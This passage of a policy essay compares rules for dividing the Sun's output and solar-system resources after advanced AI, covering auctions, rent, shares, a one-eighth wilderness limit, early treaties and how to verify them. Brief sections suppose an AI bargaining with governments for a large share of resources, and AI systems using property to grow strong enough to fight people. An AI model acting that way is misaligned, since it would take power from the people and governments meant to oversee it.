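An auction would give resources to the highest bidders, and sharing the revenue would compensate everyone else. *AI 2040*'s supplementary material discusses auctions for whole galaxies, as Astral Codex Ten reports. The main defect of an auction is that whoever is richest at the time would probably win. An early auction would also raise little compared with the value of what it sold. The world's total wealth is roughly $400 trillion, so even if bidders spent all of it on the Sun's output, each person would receive only a single payment of about $48,000.

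Charging rent avoids that problem, because payments can rise as sunlight becomes more valuable. Under common ownership, everyone would own the resources, users would pay rent into a public fund, and the fund would pay it out, much as Alaska pays its residents a dividend from oil. This approach is consistent with the Moon Agreement's "common heritage" principle and with Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which urges the political left to defend space as a commons.

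Martinez and Johnson object that declaring common ownership would itself be a huge seizure of the natural world. This would not rule out rent, because a treaty could charge for the use of sunlight without anyone owning it. They also cite a 2023 study of space agreements which found that richer countries use the language of commons less. This suggests that richer countries would be the ones to refuse to sign a treaty.

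Rent also leaves people dependent on whoever runs the fund. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to share wealth on Earth once machines do most of the work. Cash payments give people the least control, because people would rely on a state that may no longer need their labour. A public investment fund gives them somewhat more, and owning company shares directly gives them more again. They would have the most control if each citizen owned equipment with a switch that could shut it down, because they could then strike by turning off machines instead of withholding labour. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches could be very dangerous. They also note that rich countries already support many people who can't work, so payments might well continue.

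Lotteries work best for things that can't be divided, such as the best launcher site on the Moon. They give everyone the same chance, and lobbying can't change the result if the draw is honest. But if the whole Sun were the prize and each UN member had one ticket, 192 of the 193 would get nothing. The shares in *AI 2040* are somewhat like lottery tickets, and a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* describes them as tickets worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe each.

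### Dividing 1% of the Sun's output

The table shows how five rules would divide 1% of the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, if each government shared its portion equally among its citizens. In the race, the United States and China start with equal amounts of equipment, which double every year, but the United States starts one year earlier. In the last row, users give up half of the power, or its value, as rent, which is divided equally among everyone.

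| Rule | United States | China | India | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 870 billion | 250 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares per state | 6.7 billion | 3.9 billion | 15 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| Equal shares per person | 54 billion | 130 billion | 510 billion | 66 billion |
| Shares by economic weight | 340 billion | 130 billion | 100 billion | 640 billion |
| Half the output paid as rent | 27 billion | 64 billion | 260 billion | 33 billion |

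The numbers are multiples of each country's present power use per head, which is roughly 8.5 kilowatts in the United States, 3.6 in China, 0.9 in India and 7 in Luxembourg. The United States produces about 26% of world output, China 17%, India 3.5% and Luxembourg 0.08%. An equal share would give each person the same number of watts, about 24 times the energy the whole world now uses. The multiple is larger for Indians only because they use less today.

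China has about 17% of the world's people and of its economic output, so it would get about the same share whether resources were divided equally per person or in proportion to output. Dividing by output would give Americans six times as much as equal shares would, and Indians only a fifth as much. In a negotiation between these two rules, China could therefore side with whichever camp offered it more on other issues.

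The first row shows why the leading states might prefer not to share. Even as the slower country, China would get nearly twice as much from a peaceful race as from equal shares per person, because a race between two countries leaves out everyone else. But Americans would have hardly any more use for 870 billion times their present power than for 54 billion times. The difference would matter mainly to a government that wanted to be stronger than its rivals.

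These fortunes would also arrive late. One terawatt, SpaceX's long-term goal for orbital computing, would be only 120 watts per person. Governments could promise to share everything above some high level without giving up much early on, but the states that expected to reach that level would have to keep the promise later.

### Leaving seven eighths alone

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose limiting the total available before anyone divides it. They argue that humanity should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material for as long as the economy grows exponentially. That eighth would have to serve all generations. The rest would be wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine.

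In "How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?", Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan propose using no more than an eighth of the solar system's material. They chose an eighth because use could then double only three more times, to a quarter, a half and then everything. They assume growth of 3.5% a year, about the rate at which iron use has grown since the early Industrial Revolution. At that rate use doubles every 20 years, so after reaching an eighth, society would have 60 years to move to an economy that needed no new material.

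Elvis and Milligan estimate that an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of 82 billion tonnes. A million is about 20 doublings, at roughly 20 years each, so they expect mining to reach the limit in about 400 years. Leaving the four largest asteroids alone would reduce the figure to about 600,000 and bring the limit forward by less than one doubling. Because the limit would not restrict anyone for centuries, they want governments to adopt it early, before companies and countries have interests to defend.

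If industry doubled every year, those 20 doublings would take 20 years, and the 60-year warning would shrink to three. In general, a limit that gives a warning time W to an industry with doubling time T has to be set at

2^(−W/T)

of the total. A ten-year warning at one doubling a year would mean stopping at about a thousandth. A 60-year warning would mean stopping at less than a billionth of a billionth, which for Mercury is about 290 tonnes, less than the 1,000-tonne seed of equipment that might start the industry.

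Elvis and Milligan reject a limit of one sixteenth or less because small errors in the assumed growth rate add up over more doublings, and a false alarm could discredit the rule. Over a century, growth of 3.5% a year produces an economy about 60% larger than growth of 3% does. Such errors are a good reason to distrust long forecasts but a weaker reason to avoid a lower limit based on measured use, since regulators could tell without a forecast when miners had used a thousandth of the resources.

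New supplies wouldn't help much either. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, enough for a little over three more doublings. Those would take more than 60 years at 3.5% growth, but at one doubling a year they would take a little over three years, less time than most spacecraft would need to get there.

The principle also puts no limit on the use of sunlight, the main prize in this contest. It covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun's material, and perhaps not Jupiter's, because lifting anything out of Jupiter's gravity takes so much energy. Mercury has about 5% of the mass of the solid planets and large moons other than Earth, and about 7% of their surface area. One actor could therefore take all of Mercury apart, build a complete Dyson swarm and stay within the one-eighth limit, provided others left enough material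 elsewhere untouched.

Elvis and Milligan propose measuring use by surface area on planets and by mass in most of the asteroid belt, and letting restraint in one place offset heavy use in another. Material from Ceres might count double, to encourage miners to go elsewhere. They acknowledge that carbon trading has a poor record, with some firms producing greenhouse gases just to earn credits. Trading in space would invite similar abuses, such as claiming credit for leaving alone a moon that nobody wanted to use. Enforcing the system would also require a survey of the solar system's resources. At 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

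Even a well-enforced limit would not settle who gets the permitted eighth. Under a first-come rule, rivals would race to use it up, and the race would end three doublings sooner than without the limit. The principle is therefore most useful alongside another rule, with a much lower limit if industry grows quickly.

### What a share contains

Ownership is fairly simple for an asteroid but harder for sunlight, because a right to an orbit doesn't guarantee any light. Dividing the sky around the Sun into wedges wouldn't work either, because a collector's orbit carries it through many wedges. A share measured in watts is more practical, as long as anyone who shades another owner has to replace the lost power or pay for it. *Splitting the sun equally* leaves the rules for close orbits open, but suggests heavy fees for blocking an inhabited planet's sunlight.

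Later generations need different protection for light and for matter. Ore left in the ground will still be there in a thousand years, but sunlight that nobody collects is lost. Later generations therefore gain nothing if light goes uncollected today, but they do gain if today's rights to it expire. Leases of 30 years might be long enough to attract builders, since collectors near the Sun would quickly gather as much energy as it took to build them, and each lease would cover less than a hundred-millionth of the Sun's remaining life. However, it would be hard to get the light back from a leaseholder who had become very powerful in the meantime.

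*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* would also leave most resources unallocated at first. It suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and each more distant shell later, under rules that people could correct between rounds. *AI 2040* considers a similar scheme that would distribute 10% now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. Applied to the solar system, this approach would allocate a small percentage of the resources at a time.

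### How free sale could undo an equal start

Equality might not last long if people could sell their shares. If half the world's people each sold their share of the Sun for $1,000, buyers could own half the Sun's output for about $4 trillion, or 1% of the world's wealth. Something like this happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* uses this example to argue for a ban on selling shares, borrowing against them or leasing them for a thousand years.

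The commenter who described *AI 2040*'s tickets doubts that most people would sell, because there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade them. There wouldn't be enough if owners demanded more than about $48,000 each. Someone living on a few dollars a day might accept much less, as many Russians did, though people would be less desperate if AI had already made them richer.

There is a good case for letting people sell their shares. Few people could use 2,000 times the world's energy, and many would rather have a house or medical treatment now. A ban would also make it harder to pool shares for large projects. Sellers need not end up poor. *Open Thread 415* calculates that after a millionfold rise in wealth, redistributing 0.0001% of it would keep people without investments as well off as they are today. Trammell and Ho describe the general argument for cash, that people can judge for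 themselves what to spend it on.

In this case, an especially strong reason to ban people from selling their shares is that concentrated ownership can take political power from people who never sold anything, and individual sellers have little reason to consider that harm. The ban's supporters add that more energy could give minds that run on computers more years of life, so people who sold early might be giving up far more than luxuries.

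A ban on sales wouldn't stop inequality by itself. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In his summary of the essay, Patel imagines the descendants of today's most patient AI investors controlling all the galaxies. But once all the sunlight has been allocated, a ban on selling shares does limit how much of it the rich can own. Short leases seem the best compromise, because they would let people earn income from their shares, and someone who accepted a low price at 20 could ask for a better one at 50.

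### Whether AI systems could own shares

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that advanced AI systems should have basic private-law rights, such as making contracts and owning property. An AI that can gain through trade, and has something to lose, has more reason to avoid conflict. By Fearon's logic, refusing any share to an AI strong enough to fight for one could make conflict more likely. The argument is much weaker for systems that people can still control, because giving them property could help them become strong enough to fight.

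*On owning galaxies* doubts that human property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, and attributes the opposite view to a lack of imagination. If it is right, none of these rules would protect people unless the most powerful AI systems respected them. That is a reason to treat safe AI as a condition for any division, but it doesn't help us choose between equal shares and an auction.

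If digital minds counted as people, giving each person an equal share would let people gain shares by copying themselves. *Splitting the sun equally* imagines someone making a million copies of themselves and collecting a million shares. Governments could fix the number of shares on a certain date and make copies split their original's share. Children born after that date would then own only what someone gave them, unless governments had reserved some shares for them. Copies and children would need separate rules, and lawmakers would have to decide which rule applied to a new digital mind that wasn't a copy.

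Banning AI ownership would be hard too. A person or company could be the legal owner while an AI made every decision, as managers already do for many wealthy families. A useful ban would have to limit who controls the collectors as well as who owns them.

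## Making a settlement bind before anyone has won

Any rule for dividing the resources needs the consent of the few countries that could otherwise take most of them. These countries have the strongest reason to consent before any of them knows who will win.

### What an early deal is worth

In their 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guarantee of 20% of all power and resources after superintelligence arrives to a 20% chance of getting everything. Both give the same amount on average, but a government that values each additional share less than the last should prefer the guarantee, because the gamble has an 80% chance of leaving it with nothing. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising in advance that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it no longer gains from making such a deal,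 because it would be giving away part of what it already held.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) puts numbers on this. Two powers each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Each values a tenfold gain equally, whether it goes from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. To a side with probability p of winning, the race is then worth as much as a guaranteed

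10^(4p)

units. At even odds that is only 100 units, so each side would prefer any guaranteed share above 1% to the race.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

An even split suits both sides until one has more than about a 92% chance of winning. But Forethought shows that, in this model, delay shrinks the expected gains from a deal, whatever the starting odds. For example, if the odds are even today and both sides expect news that will move them to 90:10 one way or the other, the gains will fall from 98% of the total to 60%. The stronger side might still hold out for better terms, but the weaker side could offer it a little more now, and both would be better off than if they waited.

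These results depend on how quickly extra resources lose their value and on how much the loser is left with. If both sides valued resources at the square root of their quantity, they would both accept an even split only until one had about a 70% chance of winning. If losing left a country with 100 units instead of 1, the limit in the original model would fall from 92% to 85%.

The argument fails when both sides are confident enough. In Forethought's model, each could believe it had a 90% chance of winning and still accept half. If each believed it had a 95% chance, each would demand 63%, and no division could satisfy both.

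It also fails for an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount. Such an AI values a sure 20% the same as a 20% chance of everything, so it would gain from a deal only what a fight would have wasted. It could still reach a deal with a cautious government. If each side had an even chance of winning, the AI would insist on at least half while the government would settle for 1%, so the AI would probably get the better terms.

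Signing early doesn't stop the winner from breaking the deal later. Forethought suggests treaties that AI systems enforce. It also suggests that both sides grow in step and punish small breaches, much as the United States and the Soviet Union policed arms treaties with satellites and inspections. Growing in step works only if no single breach can be decisive. If both sides agree to double their industry every two years and one secretly doubles every year, after six months it will be 19% larger than its rival. If it secretly doubles every month, it will be more than 50 times larger.

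### What governments could agree to

The strictest option that MacAskill and Moorhouse list is a ban on owning or using resources beyond Earth. It is easy to monitor, because any mine would breach it. But it would stop a Moon base from using local ice, and the 77 signatories of the Artemis Accords have already endorsed extraction.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay by MacAskill, allows for narrower bans on certain types or quantities of resources. A quantity limit looks more promising, because governments could set it high enough that it wouldn't constrain them for years. If each country were limited to a millionth of the Sun's output, it could still use 20 million times as much energy as the whole world uses now. Energy use would have to double about 24 times from the world's current level before a country reached that limit, and no country that stayed within it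 could dominate the others.

The 2025 essay also proposes requiring UN approval before anyone claims or uses space resources. The effect would depend on which UN body gave the approval. In the Security Council, the United States, China and Russia could each veto a rival's project, but India and Japan could not. In the General Assembly, countries that can't reach space would have a majority. COPUOS would give each of its 110 members a veto. The later essay proposes only "multilateral approval", which leaves the choice of body open. The countries able to build in space would probably accept only a body in which they had a veto, and that body might approve nothing.

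Norms and non-binding agreements are quicker to reach than binding ones. They wouldn't restrain a determined builder, but they could help other governments agree on when to object. MacAskill recommends norms for today's small projects that would still work for very large ones. One such norm might be for operators to publish how much material they have removed and how much power they collect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would also require wide international consent for missions beyond the solar system. They think such a clause might pass easily because hardly anyone in space law is thinking about it. It would need an exception for science, since five NASA probes are already on their way out of the solar system. The exception would be hard to police because a self-copying cargo might weigh only 30 grams, so inspectors would have to examine every probe before launch.

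80,000 Hours doubts that governments could agree to long delays in general, given the commercial and military interests in space. It sees more promise in deciding beforehand how to allocate property and settle disputes.

### Rules that switch on later

Governments may more readily accept a limit that applies only after an event many of them don't expect to happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest "if-then" agreements that would take effect when an intelligence explosion began or when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They suggest using the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers as a marker for the intelligence explosion. The table also includes a physical trigger for comparison.

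| Trigger | Possible measure | How to dodge it | Time left once it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of AI researchers' work | Company records, benchmarks, an expert panel | Have people sign off on work that AI did; hide internal models | Probably some years before space industry is large |
| Space economy reaches 1% of Earth's | Sales and investment | Use the output and sell nothing | Fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's economy |
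| Power collected in space reaches 190 gigawatts, 1% of the world's present use | Area and heat of collectors | Hide collectors or understate their output | Fewer than seven doublings to match present world use |

The AI trigger would give the earliest warning, because robots and factories would still have to multiply before anyone could build much in space. But "half the work" is hard to define. A trigger based on writing code would already have fired at the leading companies, but one based on choosing which experiments to run might not have.

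The 1% trigger depends even more on definitions. Common estimates put the space economy at around $600 billion a year, about half a per cent of world output, but most of that comes from services such as television and navigation. By that measure, the space economy's share of world output would have to double to reach the trigger. If only goods made from space materials count, the space economy is close to zero. A swarm that used its own power would have no sales to count.

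A trigger set as a percentage of Earth's economy also might never be reached. If industry on Earth and in space both doubled every year, the ratio between them would stay the same. A fixed trigger of 190 gigawatts avoids this problem, but it could cause a false alarm, since a million Starmind satellites with 250-kilowatt arrays would exceed it without any self-copying industry. A false alarm would do little harm if passing 190 gigawatts led only to inspections and a conference, with binding limits starting at a higher level.

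Governments have to write the rule before the trigger fires, and the rule has to take effect automatically. Otherwise, any trigger could fire too late. Suppose writing the rule took four years, about as long as the Hague working group needed for its framework, and Earth's economy didn't grow in that time. A space economy that started at 1% of the size of Earth's and doubled every year would reach 16%. If it doubled every month, it would overtake Earth's in seven months.

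MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes holding a convention when the intelligence explosion begins. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when it had begun. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month, as it had promised, and host talks on treaties, including one on space resources. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

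A month is too short to decide from scratch who owns the solar system. MacAskill responds that planning a convention would encourage people to draft proposals early, as they often do before a new country adopts a constitution. The plan also works only if the United States is more than a month ahead and progress is slow enough that the talks don't come too late.

### Checking what others build

Verification is central to any such deal because the parties do not trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say the same of their draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict AI training and dangerous AI research. Their agreement would also delay the contest in space, since a fast contest would depend on advanced AI.

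Payload inspection is the natural first step because there are few launch sites. Inspectors could weigh and list everything on board, but drills, smelters and machines for making solar panels could be used for either a legitimate mine or a swarm. The equipment needed to start a swarm might travel on only ten of the roughly 1,500 flights a year that Starmind alone would need, so inspectors would have to check every cargo.

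Tracking is weaker far from Earth. A 1975 convention requires states to register the objects they launch, with basic details of their orbits, but it does not cover objects built in space. A new treaty could require every spacecraft and collector around the Sun to carry a radio beacon and follow a published path. Any unannounced object would then be a breach of the treaty, whatever its purpose.

In the forecast that has a swarm taking 20 to 60 years to build, a builder has about a 20% chance of disguising the start of construction as asteroid mining, and even then not for long. The builder could turn thin collectors edge-on to Earth, work on the far side of the Sun, and describe any collectors that others noticed as the mine's power supply.

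One objection is that nobody could hide the preparations, because most of the machines don't exist yet and developing them might take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme. This is a good reason to doubt a secret project in the next few years. The objection is weaker once companies have openly developed the machines for mining, because a builder would then have to hide only its plans for them.

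Telescopes could make even that difficult. A flat collector in the same plane as Earth's orbit, but closer to the Sun, could stay edge-on to Earth only by turning partly away from the Sun, which would reduce its power by about 36% on average. A second telescope elsewhere on Earth's orbit would prevent this, because a collector edge-on to both telescopes would also be edge-on to the Sun and collect almost no power. The far side of the Sun would not stay hidden either, since two NASA probes, one on each side of the Sun, were already watching it in 2011.

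The Sun's glare is a harder problem. Collectors at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun never appear more than 18° from it in Earth's sky. NEO Surveyor, NASA's planned asteroid-hunting telescope, will not observe within 45° of the Sun. Monitors would need a telescope closer to the Sun than the collectors, pointed outward.

Building in secret could be valuable even for a short time. If industry doubled every year, a side that hid its growth for two years would have four times the industry of a rival that started equal, and would eventually get 80% of the resources. If industry doubled every month, two months would be enough. Inspectors therefore have to report more often than the industry doubles.

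The parties to a settlement would also do better to check quantities than intentions. A mine that sells metal has customers and cargo ships. If a mine doubles its collector area every year and ships nothing, that is cause for concern almost regardless of its purpose.

Limits on self-replicating machines would slow everyone down and make growth easier to measure. The most practical limit is probably a ban on making advanced chips in space. Every new factory would then need chips from Earth, so inspectors could estimate growth from chip shipments, and governments could cut off a violator. But the ban would give the countries that make chips great power over everyone else, and it would fail if someone built a hidden chip factory.

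### Objections to acting early

The most common doubt is whether a dominant country would obey a treaty it signed when it was weaker. Barentine (2026) argues in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the space institutions of the Cold War no longer do what their founders intended. Sandler is more positive about the existing treaties and calls them the only rules that spacefaring countries consistently observe, but doubts that major powers would accept new customary law against their interests. Compliance so far is weak evidence that a dominant country would obey, because no country has yet had much to gain by breaking the ban on appropriation.

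MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that law can matter before anyone is dominant. If taking exclusive control of space resources were clearly illegal, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. A treaty would help them agree on when to act, even if it couldn't restrain a country that had already won. This is a good reason to prefer a precise limit to a vague principle, since governments can argue about what counts as "appropriation" until it is too late to act.

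A different objection is that aligned superintelligence could settle these questions later, and more wisely. According to a comment on *AI 2040*, for example, its space supplement leaves the exact definitions of torture and slavery partly to superintelligent AI. A comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* goes further and proposes that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence that serves "the good", instead of dividing resources.

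Waiting makes sense for hard moral questions, but not for deals that depend on nobody knowing who will win. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence might not want to ask it for a fair division. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and early ones can last. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, when the COPUOS principles are due, and noted that the last significant agreement had stood for nearly 60 years.

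Slowing AI down would leave more time, but perhaps not enough. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a growth rate for the slowdown in *AI 2040*. At that rate, ten years of delay would still allow roughly thousandfold growth.

Early rules might also lock in a bad division, because governments could sign away resources whose value they didn't yet understand. Forethought suggests several safeguards. Negotiators could limit how much of the future any early deal covers, or let a later AI cancel terms that were clearly unwise when the parties agreed to them. They could also start with resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. In 1991, when a review first became possible, its members agreed to ban mining.

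MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that new laws expire unless governments renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a limit of 19 years, and Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements that they replaced after nine years. Both periods are too long for a fast-growing industry, since one that doubles every year would grow about 500-fold in nine years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. For space, a threshold based on the amount of power collected would be easier to check.

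Temporary deals give each side a reason to race for a strong position before the next negotiation. It would be safer to make the overall limit permanent and let the detailed rules expire.

Restraint might let the least scrupulous take the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a race for new resources rewards whoever is most willing to grab them first, and that careful actors may lower their standards to keep up. Restraint therefore has to be mutual, and each side must be able to resume expansion quickly if another cheats. A country could build rockets and factories on Earth without launching them, so that it could respond within weeks.

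### How a settlement could fail

| Failure | Early sign | What others could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The limit never takes effect | Governments still disagree about the trigger while industry grows past it | Adopt the limit through their own licences |
| A party builds in secret | It has more power or metal than its customers need, or turns inspectors away | Stop chip exports and match its growth |
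| The leader prepares to leave | It stockpiles rockets or builds chip factories off Earth | Impose sanctions while it still needs supplies |
| Exemptions swallow the rule | Large "scientific" or military projects fall outside the limits | Count every collector, whatever its purpose |
| A few buyers gather the shares | People sell or lease their shares in bulk at low prices | Cap holdings and shorten leases |
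| A temporary deal unravels | Both sides build faster as the expiry date approaches | Agree on the next term early |

A chip factory off Earth would be the most serious of these signs. Once it was running, other countries could no longer restrain the leader by cutting off supplies. They would have to outgrow the leader, attack it or accept its terms.
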